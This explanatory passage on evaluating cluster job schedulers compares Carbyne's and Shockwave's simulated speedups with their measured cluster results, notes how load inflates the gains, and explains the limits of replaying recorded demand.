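Simulators can exaggerate the benefits of a scheduler. Grandl and colleagues ran the same database benchmark on their cluster and in their simulator. The median job ran 1.36 times as fast under Carbyne as under DRF on the cluster, and 1.59 times as fast in the simulator. The 5% of jobs that gained the most ran at least 1.88 times as fast on the cluster and at least 7.67 times as fast in the simulator. They attribute the difference to failures and delays that the simulator leaves out. Their simulations of Facebook's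 and Microsoft's workloads, in which the median job ran more than twice as fast, are therefore probably too optimistic. Shockwave's simulated results were within about 5% of its cluster results, so its simulations of up to 256 GPUs are more credible.

Most of these tests also ran on busy systems, where the choice of scheduler matters most. Zheng and colleagues found that Shockwave's lead shrank when fewer jobs competed. Carbyne's median lead over DRF in simulation was 1.57 at normal load and 2.22 at four times that load. On a cluster that is often half empty, the gains would probably be smaller than the published ones.

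Tests that replay recorded demand, such as the lending tests on Google's records, also can't capture how users would react to the new rule. Users might hide a need to gain priority later, or they might submit more work because results come faster, which would lengthen the queues again. Only a trial with real users over weeks or months could measure either effect.
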